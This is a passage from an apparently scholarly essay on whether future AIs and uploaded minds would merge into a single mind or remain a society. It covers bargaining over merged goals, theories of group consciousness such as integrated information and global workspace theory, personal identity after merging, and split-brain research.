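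Even if selection favours merging, it might not produce a single mind. Sotala and Valpola compare merging minds to bacteria, which pass useful genes to one another without needing to protect a genetic identity. But bacteria have exchanged genes for billions of years and remain separate organisms. By the same analogy, minds with loose boundaries could share memories freely without becoming fewer.

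### Copies that act as one

Uploads could get much of the benefit of trust without connecting their minds. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes *superorganisms*, groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

The group saves a worker's mind while she is rested, alert and well prepared. For each short job, it starts a new copy from that saved state and deletes the copy when the job is done. No copy is ever tired, and none runs long enough for its goals to drift. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest.

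Copying alone does not produce loyalty. A copy of a selfish person is also selfish, so the two would compete for things they both want, such as a house. A superorganism needs members who care more about a cause than about their own survival, or who regard their own deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Shulman adds that even a founder who cares only about her own future copies has a reason to make them care about one another.

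Such a group could be dangerous to its neighbours. In one of Shulman's examples, a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would dread such a victory, but a superorganism could treat the losses as routine deletions and replace the dead from saved copies.

Joining the copies' minds would mainly add memory. When a copy is deleted after an hour, everything it noticed but didn't report is lost, whereas merged copies could keep all of it. But new experience makes copies drift apart, which is why the group deletes them. Merging with outsiders might add more, because a thousand copies of one economist know no more physics than the original did. However, the group can't assume that outsiders share its goals.

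### Merging goals by bargain

Minds with different goals could also combine their goals without combining their thoughts. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and worry about what the other side is hiding. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but then have to keep managers and staff working for the owners instead of for themselves. Dai suggests that AIs could avoid this problem by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property.

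The weighted average comes from economics. Economists give each outcome a number, its *utility*, for how much someone wants it. They choose the scale so that a 50 percent chance of 10, with nothing otherwise, is worth as much as a certain 5. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, what follows if a group chooses consistently under uncertainty and always prefers whatever all its members prefer. Its choices then maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

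U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂.

The table applies this to two invented minds that share a solar system. One wants forests and the other wants telescopes. In the last column, the forest mind has a weight of 0.8.

| Plan | Utility for the forest mind | Utility for the telescope mind | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests everywhere | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Telescopes everywhere | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
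| Forests on warm worlds, telescopes on cold ones | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.2 |

With equal weights, the joint mind chooses the mixed plan. If the telescope mind has a weight of 0.2 and the other mind 0.8, the joint mind plants forests everywhere and the telescope mind gets nothing.

Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *values handshakes* that rival superintelligences could merge in proportion to their strength, or to their chances of winning a war. The forest example shows a problem with this. Suppose the forest mind has an 80 percent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 1 unit of utility. The telescope mind can expect 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 from fighting but gets zero from a merger with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so it should refuse to merge. Both minds would do better than war by tossing a coin between forests everywhere and the mixed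 plan, which gives them 8.5 and 4 on average. But with fixed weights, those two plans have equal weighted sums only when the forest mind's weight is 8/11, or about 0.73. Bargainers therefore have to agree on the outcome as well as the weights.

They also have to agree on a scale, because utility has no natural unit. Tripling all the forest mind's numbers leaves its preferences unchanged, but with equal weights, the sum for forests everywhere would then be 15 and the sum for the mixed plan only 14.5. Each side therefore has a reason to overstate how much is at stake for it.

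Separate agents can adopt a common goal and stay separate. Oesterheld considers civilisations in distant parts of the universe or multiverse, and argues that they would gain most if they all pursued the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Rivals may not even need a common goal. Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that they can often expect more from a compromise than from a fight in which the winner takes all. He recommends tolerance, democracy and trade as ways to reach a compromise.

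### When the parties disagree about facts

Harsanyi's formula works well when both sides hold the same beliefs. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that when beliefs differ, fixed weights can leave both sides worse off than they need to be. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob.

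Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each of them then expects

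0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Both prefer this arrangement, although at most one will be pleased with the result. No fixed pair of weights lets both expect 27.

Critch's general rule applies to every *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one side without making it worse for the other. Such a policy multiplies each side's starting weight by the probability that side assigned to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The machine now gives Alice's interests nine times the weight of Bob's, so she gets the cake.

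These shifts can add up. Suppose 20 events happen in a row, and Alice had given each a probability of 60 percent while Bob had given each 50 percent. Her weight is then about 38 times his, since (0.6 ÷ 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 38. A merger of equals can turn into a machine that works almost entirely for one of them, and both would have agreed to this in advance because each trusted their own predictions.

Dai had proposed averaging the beliefs along with the goals. With equal weights, a robot built that way would cut the cake in half whatever colour it saw. Alice and Bob would each get 20 and miss the better deal.

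The rule assumes that Alice and Bob each know what the other believes and still disagree. Two minds that shared all their memories might well come to agree, and their weights would then stop shifting. Shifting weights therefore matter most when the parties combine their goals but not their memories. Critch warns that his condition is too weak to settle a bargain by itself, since a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob can be Pareto-optimal. A fuller theory would have to include what each side could get without a deal, what they might give up for each other's information, and how to stop them from lying about their beliefs.

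Critch's machine must use Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for Alice, and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. It acts as one agent but uses two sets of beliefs about the world. Mathematically, it behaves just like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it lives in, so an observer could not tell from its behaviour alone which description is better.

### What it takes to trust the deal

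Dai thinks it is much easier to check a new AI while building it than to verify what program an existing AI is running. The two parties could build the new AI where both can watch, and hand over their property gradually so that neither gains much by backing out. But watching would not be enough with today's methods, because training produces billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. The parties would need to read the AI's goals from those numbers, or use a design that lets them prove how it will behave.

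Each side also has to know that the other has not held anything back. A spare copy of the telescope mind, hidden on a comet, could restart the rivalry. And once one side loses a bet like the one about the cake, it has a motive to leave. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if people remain willing to uphold them afterwards. Handing everything to the joint AI removes the means to leave, but also any remedy if the AI turns out badly.

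Shulman describes a way to enforce agreements between minds that stay separate. Two nations, each governed by its own superorganism, form inspection teams with copies from both. The teams run inside a program whose code everyone can read, and any member can raise the alarm. Their messages are short and public, which makes it hard to smuggle out secrets. Regular resets to a saved state erase anything an inspector might have learned for use in an attack. These teams work only because their members are independent, since merged inspectors could not check on each other. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could join such a system and form a singleton, and its members would still be separate minds.

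Dai thinks a society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. He sees a possible obstacle if they merge by rewriting their own goals instead of building a new AI. They may need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone has really changed, and there is none once only two groups are left. His later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, still treats easy coordination among AIs as likely, with merger as one example.

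### The case for a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think the picture of one colossal mind is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They expect intelligence to grow like a city.

Their main argument is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions that outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them. In their view, large language models continue this sequence because they learn from what vast numbers of people have written.

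Evans and colleagues also point to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In models such as DeepSeek-R1, these steps resemble a debate between several points of view, although training reportedly rewarded only correct answers. Evans and colleagues take this as a sign that good reasoning is social even inside one system.

In the future they describe, billions of people and even more AI agents work in shifting teams. An agent with a hard problem might split into copies, give each a part, and recombine the results. Institutions would keep order, just as a court can function no matter who serves as judge, attorney and jury. AI systems would also check one another because, in their view, no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself.

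That last claim is about what would be good, and a world that badly needs checks and balances may still fail to keep them. The evidence from reasoning models is ambiguous too. Because the debate takes place inside one model, it is at least as good evidence for Minsky's idea that a mind can be a society as for the idea that separate systems will stay separate. Agents that split and recombine are already merging, if only briefly. Throughout the history that Evans and colleagues describe, people formed societies partly because they had no way to join their brains and talking was the best link available.

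Pluralists also argue from ecology. Millidge observes in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. A creature has limited energy, so being better at one thing usually means being worse at another. When a species becomes very common, every other species also gains more by specialising against it, which biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*. A mind that kept absorbing its neighbours might meet the same resistance, as long as its rivals together were stronger than it.

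### Cells, colonies and slime moulds

Evans and colleagues place their forecast in a series that biologists call the *major evolutionary transitions*, in which smaller living units combined into larger ones. But in several of these transitions the units lost their independence, which is the kind of tight integration that Evans and colleagues consider unlikely for minds. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer survive outside the cell. Similarly, a liver cell cannot leave the body and live on its own.

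Millidge thinks AI could bring a transition of this kind. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and tax collectors who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. Without that obstacle, separate minds might combine into "super-minds" as cells once combined into animals, and the process might end in a singleton. He adds that minds free to refuse would join only if the super-mind offered values they could accept.

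He also considers a looser outcome in which minds might join for a project and separate afterwards, as slime mould cells live apart, gather to reproduce, and then scatter again. A permanent super-mind would have to guard against parts that, like cancer cells, multiply at the expense of the whole.

Kinship helps to explain why cells in an animal cooperate so completely. Nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, so a liver cell's genes reach the next generation through an egg or sperm cell even though the liver cell has no offspring. Shulman's copies are in a similar position. AIs from rival companies are more like the bacteria that became mitochondria, which were unrelated to the cells that took them in. Partnerships between unrelated organisms can become permanent, but they start with a greater conflict of interest. Full integration therefore looks easier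 within one family of copies than between families, although copies in the same family have the least new knowledge to gain from it.

The analogy is also weak because a liver cell has no mind. The transitions that did involve creatures with brains led to insect colonies and human societies. Most worker ants leave no offspring, and a colony can behave much like a single animal, but each ant still has her own brain. Evolution has thus produced groups that act as units without joining their members' brains. This is only weak evidence about minds that could be joined by a cable, because ants never had such a direct link between their brains.

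### What each gain requires

A self-interested mind has no reason to merge more closely than it needs to. The table lists each gain from merging alongside the loosest arrangement that might provide it.

| Gain | Loosest arrangement | Degree of unity |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a costly fight | A compromise with inspectors from both sides | Exchanging messages |
| Ending free-riding | Copies or separate minds that pursue the same goal | Shared goals |
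| Using each other's facts and skills | A common library of memories, if knowledge travels without preferences | Shared memory |
| A deal nobody can leave | A new AI that takes over everyone's property | One agent |
| Noticing connections nobody knew to look for | A very close link, or a new mind with both sets of knowledge | One agent, perhaps one subject of experience |

The minds most likely to benefit from a full merger have compatible goals, very different knowledge and little attachment to staying separate. A weaker party may lose if the merged mind gives its goals too little weight, as may any party that has promised to keep secrets. If minds can easily trade with and inspect each other, even compatible ones may gain little from merging.

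None of these gains clearly requires a single subject of experience, and selection by earnings would not favour having one. If a mind with ten streams of experience does the same work at the same cost as a mind with one, employers have no reason to prefer either. Sotala and Valpola's exocortex might even give minds an incentive to keep several trains of thought, because a merged mind that can attend to ten jobs at once should earn more than a merged mind limited to a single job.

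## Theories of mind: when do many parts make one mind?

Anyone invited to join a merged mind would want to know whether they would still exist afterwards, even if employers may not care how many streams of experience it has. The answer depends on what makes many parts into one mind. Theories of consciousness disagree about this so sharply that they imply opposite conclusions about whether the same planet of machine intelligence is one mind.

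### Agents without a point of view

A person is both an agent, with goals to act on, and a subject, with a point of view, so the two ideas are easy to confuse.

Suppose the three directors of a furniture company agree to build a factory if demand is rising and timber will stay cheap. Ana believes both, Ben believes only that demand is rising, and Carla believes only that timber will stay cheap. They vote on each question separately, and each gets two votes out of three, so the company builds. It borrows money, hires staff and defends the plan to its bank, even though two of its three directors reject the conclusion the plan is based on.

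In *Consciousness Incorporated*, Pettit sees good grounds for treating an incorporated group as a new entity with beliefs and desires partly independent of its members'. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that companies, courts and states can be agents but tentatively argues that they are not conscious. Good management doesn't settle whether a company is conscious. If its factory fails, two of its members may both lie awake worrying, but the company can repay its loan without anybody feeling both worries at once.

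A subject can also be a poor agent. Someone with a high fever may have a single, vivid point of view yet pursue no goal. Evidence that a planet full of computers acts as a unit would therefore support only the weaker reading of assumption 6, which is that close linking yields one agent.

### From rabbits to the United States

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2014), Schwitzgebel argues that many philosophers already hold views that commit them to group consciousness. Materialists think people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, and that no soul is needed. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and most would accept that an alien who joked, traded and wrote philosophy was conscious too, whatever its body looked like.

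Schwitzgebel then invents two such aliens. Sirian supersquids keep most of their brains in a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea while light signals keep their thinking integrated. Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects that do the work of neurons. Antheads love Shakespeare, though none of the insects knows who he was. If both species are conscious, a mind can have gaps between its parts, and those parts can be animals.

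The last step compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with roughly 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Most of what Americans look at results from what people have done. If one three-hundredth of it counts as communication between them, the total is

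3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

This count is generous, because much of that light comes from painted walls and parked cars, which people made but are not using to communicate. Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity alone is not enough and relies more on behaviour. The country pursues goals, responds to threats, counts its own population and announces its positions to other countries, and he doubts that a hamster does these things better.

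### Objections to a conscious country

Some philosophers deny that a group can be a single mind because they hold that one mind can't contain others. In 1965 Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing able to feel pain has parts that can feel pain separately, to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single being that feels pain. Ned Block objected that if tiny conscious creatures each took over the job of one neuron in your brain, Putnam's rule would imply that you were unconscious, even though you would still talk about your feelings exactly as before.

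Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, proposes a narrower rule that denies consciousness only to groups whose conscious members stand in a certain functional relation to the whole group. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that this rule may not exclude the groups that actually exist. He also objects that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, and that it looks ad hoc.

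David Chalmers suggested a different objection to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. If an anthead had only two little people in its hump, who steered it by talking to each other, almost all its intelligence would come from the two of them and very little from their conversation, so it seems wrong to credit it with a mind of its own. A country might be similar. Schwitzgebel answers that a country has hundreds of millions of members exchanging huge amounts of information, and that a rabbit also relies on specialised subsystems for much of its thinking, such as spotting a snake.

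The number of members does not fully answer Chalmers's objection, because engineers still design a nation's bridges mostly in their own heads. The objection would matter most for a planet of AIs that are each as clever as a person, and least for a planet of simple processors that can't think alone.

The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness needs brain regions that exchange a lot of information and stay closely synchronized. A country lacks this exchange and synchrony, as would any very large computer that thinks fast. Schwitzgebel replies by imagining planet-sized aliens whose signals take hours to arrive. If they behaved as intelligently as we do, only slowly, he sees no principled reason to deny them consciousness. Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on other beings' minds, as a thermometer's reading depends on the people who marked the scale. But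 a country's citizens are part of it, unlike the people who use a thermometer.

Block and John Searle instead think consciousness requires something like human biology. Searle thinks no arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could be conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues against this view by imagining tiny machines that replace a person's neurons one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did, so that the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness might vanish with a single replacement, fade while the person insists that nothing has happened, or stay throughout. Chalmers finds the last far more plausible. His argument assumes that a machine can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

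Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious or has only challenged materialists to explain why it isn't. The second reading is safer, because terms such as "sophisticated information processing" are loose enough to fit a country, and a more exact theory might not fit one.

### Integrated information and the exclusion rule

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist, proposed *integrated information theory*, which is much more exact. Tononi and Koch (2015) start from five features they find in every experience: intrinsic existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion. From these they derive what a physical system must be like to have experiences. Integration and exclusion are the most relevant to merger.

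Integration means that the whole does something its parts would not do separately. The theory measures it with a number called Φ (phi), which is roughly how much difference it would make to cut the system in two at the place where the cut matters least. Two desktop computers joined by a thin cable have a low Φ as a pair, because cutting the cable would hardly change how either one works.

SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory* (2019) explains that when several systems overlap, exclusion means only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. A region of a person's brain, the whole brain, and the pair formed by that person and someone they are talking to all overlap, so at most one of them has a mind.

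In an example with invented numbers, two brains, A and B, each have a Φ of 10, and every million nerve fibres between them adds 0.2 to the Φ of the pair. A real calculation would also adjust each brain's own Φ as fibres were added.

| Fibres between the brains | Φ of A | Φ of B | Φ of the pair | Conscious systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 | A and B |
| 20 million | 10 | 10 | 4 | A and B |
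| 49 million | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | A and B |
| 51 million | 10 | 10 | 10.2 | The pair only |
| 80 million | 10 | 10 | 16 | The pair only |

Most of the fibres make no difference to the number of minds. Then, somewhere around the fifty-millionth, two minds end and one begins.

Christof Koch accepts this consequence in a conversation with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, published by Mind Matters (2025). If a modest number of fibres connected their brains, Koch says, he would see what Egnor sees but still be Christof, as if using virtual reality. Past the threshold, he says, both men would disappear, leaving one consciousness with two mouths and four arms. Egnor objects that twins joined at the brain already provide a natural test.

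Under exclusion, a networked planet and the people in it cannot both be conscious. People who use today's internet stay conscious because each brain is presumably far better integrated than the network. If the network's Φ ever exceeded that of their brains, they would all lose consciousness at once, though their behavior might not change. This would require strong links even across the network's weakest cut, and a planet-sized computer like Sandberg's Zeus has relatively few long-distance links. The highest Φ might therefore belong to regions no larger than a building, in which case the planet would contain an enormous number of small minds.

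A merged machine intelligence might also contain no mind. Tononi and Koch hold that an ordinary digital computer would experience next to nothing even while perfectly simulating a human brain, because Φ depends on the physical circuits, not the program. According to Nautilus' *What counts as consciousness*, this is one reason Koch doubts that people can upload their minds, though he takes the idea of fusing brains seriously.

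*Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2015) similarly distinguishes two kinds of material. *Computronium* is the most general substance that can process information as a computer does. *Perceptronium* is the most general substance that feels self-aware, and it must also be integrated and influenced mostly by its own internal workings. Builders who wanted only computing would have no reason to choose perceptronium, so they could fill a solar system with computronium without creating any new experience.

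### Doubts about integrated information

The theory assigns some consciousness to very simple things. Tononi accepts that a photodiode, a light sensor, could have a minimal amount, and Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* recalls Koch's conjecture that a single proton might too. Many people find this absurd. Accepting it also weakens Tononi's defence of exclusion, which rests partly on how absurd a group mind seems. Schwitzgebel asks why someone who accepts that a photodiode is conscious should deny that two people talking are, as a pair, slightly conscious.

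Schwitzgebel also imagines an election with so many ballot questions, organised in the right way, that the electorate becomes better integrated than any voter's brain. One more mailed ballot could then end every voter's consciousness without changing what any of them did or said. *Mind is uncountable*, a forum post, starts from the opposite principle, that tiny physical changes make only tiny mental changes. If so, some cases between two minds and one must have no exact number of minds.

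A gradual process can produce an abrupt change, as when cooling water freezes. But ice behaves differently from water, while the fifty-millionth fibre might change nothing that anyone could observe. Chalmers's doubts about consciousness vanishing when one neuron is replaced also apply here, although in the fibre example consciousness moves to a larger system instead of disappearing.

In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, partly because experiments had not tested its central claims. Defenders answered that the theory makes predictions about brains, and a large collaboration had already set out to compare some of these with the predictions of a rival theory. The full results, published in 2025, challenged both theories. The back of the brain, where supporters of integrated information theory locate consciousness,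 did not stay synchronized for as long as they had predicted. That result counts against one account of how the theory applies to brains, but the experiments did not test exclusion.

Calculating Φ directly is infeasible. A system of 300 parts can be split in two in 2²⁹⁹ ways, about 10⁹⁰, and the theory also requires a search through overlapping subsystems. Different approximations can disagree. List's argument that today's organisations lack consciousness therefore rests on the reasonable guess that each person's brain is far more integrated internally than people are with one another. *What it might be like to be a group agent* responds that groups could in principle become integrated enough to be conscious, which is compatible with his guess about the present.

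### One broadcast for a whole planet

The rival theory in that experiment was *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed for the brain. It holds that many specialised processes work unconsciously and compete for attention. The winning process broadcasts its information to all the others, which can then use it for memory, speech and decisions. "Consciousness is the global availability of information," Dehaene says in a press report reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Koch Chalmers Leading Theories of Consciousness*.

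Sotala and Valpola describe evidence that a person's ability to report and remember an image depends on how far activity spreads through the brain. A faint image may activate only the part of the brain that first receives it, and the person denies having seen anything. A stronger image also activates neighbouring areas, and the person can report it if asked immediately but otherwise forgets it. Only activity across the whole cortex leaves a lasting memory.

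Similarly, a message from one region of a planet-sized mind would have to reach all the others, and they would have to use it together. Live television meets only the first requirement, because a billion people can watch the same football final and still make their own separate plans afterward.

The broadcast would need fairly little bandwidth. Sending one megabit a second to ten billion processors means delivering 10¹⁶ bits a second, while sending a separate stream of that size from every processor to every other would take 10²⁶. Signal delay would limit how fast the system could think, but the theory doesn't obviously require a minimum speed.

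The requirement that processors take turns is harder to meet. If ten billion processors shared one workspace that broadcast three messages a second, each would get a turn about once a century. Most of the planet's work would have to happen outside the planetary mind's consciousness. Owners who wanted their computers to do many things at once would probably set up many smaller workspaces, and the result would again look like a society.

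Global workspace theory also has no exclusion rule. If people served as the specialised processes of a planetary workspace, each brain would still broadcast messages within itself. Each person would therefore presumably stay conscious, and the planet would have a group mind without its members merging.

### Sharing experiences without disappearing

The philosopher Luke Roelofs has worked out in more detail how one mind could contain others. In *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects* (2016), Roelofs asks whether the relation that joins your experiences to one another could also join them to someone else's.

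One argument against this supposes that Mina tastes coffee, Tom hears rain, and the two experiences are unified. There must then be a larger experience of both, and somebody must have it. Whoever has it tastes the coffee and hears the rain. But if each experience can belong to only one subject, this person must be Mina, because she tastes the coffee, and also Tom, because he hears the rain, so Mina and Tom would have been one person all along.

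Roelofs rejects the assumption that only one subject can have a given experience. When you have a headache, it seems natural to say that your brain has it too, but there is still only one headache. You and your brain can share it because you overlap. Roelofs concludes that sharing is probably possible only between subjects that overlap, either because one is part of the other or because they have a part in common. On this view, two people with separate brains and an ordinary telephone line could not share an experience, but two people who shared part of an exocortex might.

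Another objection is that experiences affect one another. Coffee may taste different when you can hear rain, so it seems that nobody could have the coffee half of a unified experience without the rain. Roelofs replies that this equivocates, because Mina's taste of coffee can depend on Tom's hearing the rain even if she doesn't experience the rain herself. Roelofs suggests that this might feel to her like looking at a house from the street, when you are aware of its back as present although you can't see it.

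A whole with conscious parts is not necessarily conscious itself. In The Brains Blog's *2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, Roelofs notes that the solar system contains his brain but is not conscious in any everyday sense. His brain controls his body but has almost no effect on the rest of the solar system. He proposes that a whole shares a part's experience to the extent that the experience responds to, controls and coordinates with what happens elsewhere in the whole. If machines filled the solar system, they would control nearly everything in it, so by this principle the solar system might share their experiences.

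A system whose parts act together would not necessarily have one unified experience. Two well-trained people could steer a robot together with no more unity between their minds than ordinary conversation produces. Something further has to bind experiences together, and Roelofs admits he has no developed theory of it. He suggests that integrated information may be part of the explanation, without Tononi's exclusion rule.

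Unity can also come in degrees. In The Brains Blog's *3. Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, Roelofs imagines Jekyll and Hyde awake in one body at the same time. When someone pricks their finger, they feel a single pain, but Hyde wants revenge while Jekyll wonders why anyone would do it. Most theories force a choice between one person and two, but Roelofs counts three subjects: Jekyll, Hyde and a less unified whole that contains both. iCog's *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* recommends a similarly relaxed attitude to how many people there are when a brain is divided.

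If Roelofs is right, assumption 6 offers a false choice between one mind and a society of minds, because both could exist in the same place. He makes a good case that this is coherent, but critics still dispute his principles, and *Putting our minds together* questions whether a whole shares its members' experiences. Even if the idea is coherent, that doesn't show that any real group has a mind.

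### Who survives a merger?

Suppose the uploads Albert and Bob merge completely into a mind that Sotala and Valpola call Albob. Albob remembers both childhoods and may feel like both men. But he can't be identical to both. If he were, Albert and Bob would be identical to each other, and they were two different people before the merge.

Psychological-continuity theories hold that a person survives as whoever carries on their mental life in the right way. Some versions require only that Albob have both sets of memories, while others also require the original thought processes to continue. Still others hold that a person can survive only as someone who continues no one else's mental life, so Albob would be a new person and neither Albert nor Bob would survive.

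Chalmers also considers two alternatives to these theories. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does. This implies that Albert and Bob died if uploading destroyed their brains, but that two living people joined by a cable would both survive. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whoever is most closely related to them. If nearly all of Albob came from Albert, Albob might be Albert, and Bob might be dead. Chalmers leans toward the psychological view but would hesitate before a destructive upload.

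Derek Parfit thought these disputes gave identity too much importance. He imagined surgeons putting each half of your brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with your memories and character. You can't be both of them. But if only one half had survived, you would have called the operation a success, and the survival of both halves can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, which comes in degrees and can continue without identity.

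Parfit also considered the reverse operation. In his 1971 case, recounted in Cochrane (2020), surgeons join half of one person's brain to half of another's in a new body. Parfit wondered whether one person's opinions would dominate or the two would compromise. On his view, that outcome is what matters, whatever we call the resulting person. If the merged person, Albob, keeps nine-tenths of Albert's aims and one-tenth of Bob's, Albert has lost little and Bob has lost nearly everything.

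Whether a forced merger is a killing depends on the theory. It kills two people if Albob is someone new, and it may kill only Bob if Albert is the closest match. On Roelofs's view, both might survive as parts of a whole that neither controls, which would be closer to captivity. On Parfit's view, the word "killing" matters less than how much of each person's character and plans the merger destroys. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) lists harms that don't depend on whether the merger counts as killing, including psychological domination and the loss of mental privacy. An irreversible forced merger would take away Bob's ability to live by his own wishes, and that loss is a large part of what makes killing wrong. A law could reasonably treat such a merger as seriously as killing, even if philosophers still disagree about whether it is one.

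Voluntary mergers raise a different problem, because consent usually includes a right to change one's mind. Once the merger is complete, only Albob is left to ask. If he says he is happy, this doesn't prove that Bob would have been, since the merger may have changed what Bob wanted. A trial connection that ends automatically after a day would let each person decide alone, though even a short merger might change both people's preferences. Sotala and Valpola also ask whether Albob has to honour contracts that Bob signed. If he did not, anyone in debt could escape it by merging.

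### What a test would have to measure

An experiment could add links between two brains a few at a time and look for a sudden change. Integrated information theory predicts that the number of minds would change suddenly, while Roelofs allows unity to increase gradually. Hearing the pair say "I" in unison would not show that they had become one subject, because two subjects could do the same. Researchers would learn more by measuring whether the pair can attend to two things at once, whether each brain remembers what the other saw, and whether these abilities change together.

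A sudden change in all of them would still not prove that exclusion was right, because a shared workspace might also switch on abruptly once messages from either brain could spread through both. To test the theories against each other, researchers would need a case where Φ and broadcasting did not rise together, such as a tightly linked pair of brains with no common broadcast.

| Approach | What it implies for a densely networked planet | What researchers would have to measure |
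|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel's materialism | A conscious planet with conscious people in it, if it acts and monitors itself as a whole | How far the planet's behaviour depends on exchanges between its parts |
| Integrated information theory | Either many separate minds or one that replaces them; almost no experience in ordinary digital computers | Φ for the planet, its regions and each brain |
| Global workspace theory | A planetary mind only if a shared broadcast guides the whole; otherwise many minds | Whether all regions receive the same messages and use them for joint memory and decisions |
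| Roelofs's combined minds | Possibly one mind containing many others, unified to some degree | What binds experiences together, and whether it operates between people |
| Biological theories | No planetary mind unless the network shares the relevant features of living brains | Which features of neurons produce consciousness |

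## Studies of divided and linked brains

Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in a small number of patients to keep severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested what the separated halves of the brain can still do together. Nobody has done the reverse experiment of joining two adult brains a few fibres at a time to see when two minds become one.

### What the patient says and what the hand does

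The experiments use the brain's crossed wiring. When someone stares at the centre of a screen, everything to the left of centre goes to the right half of the brain, and everything to the right goes to the left half. Each half mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left half can produce speech. This hardly matters in an uncut brain, because the corpus callosum passes the information across. After the operation, a word flashed on the left stays mostly in the right half, which usually can't produce speech.

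*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient known as Joe. When a researcher flashed the word "Texas" to his left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but his spoken comments gave no sign that he knew why. Touch gives similar results. According to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), a patient who holds a comb in the left hand with closed eyes can't name it, but will run it through their hair if asked to use it.

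The two halves also fail to combine what they receive. Researchers showed one patient the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun. The drawing showed what each word means separately, but not the idea that comes from combining them. Sotala and Valpola's economist and physicist would merge to gain ideas of this kind.

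The neuroscientist Roger Sperry ran the early experiments with his student Michael Gazzaniga. Sperry concluded that each patient had "two separate conscious entities or minds" (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). Some of the best evidence for this view comes from tasks that patients do better than healthy people. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, while healthy volunteers could not remember both. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the researchers divided the display between the two sides, which did not help healthy volunteers.

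Split-brain patients' daily lives suggest that they have only one mind. De Haan and colleagues note that patients generally behave normally and report feeling unchanged after the operation. If a second mind had spent years in the right half of the brain without control of speech, it should have found some way to protest. However, nobody has systematically observed these patients outside the laboratory, and a second mind with little language might not know it had anything to protest about.

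### One agent, or two that signal to each other

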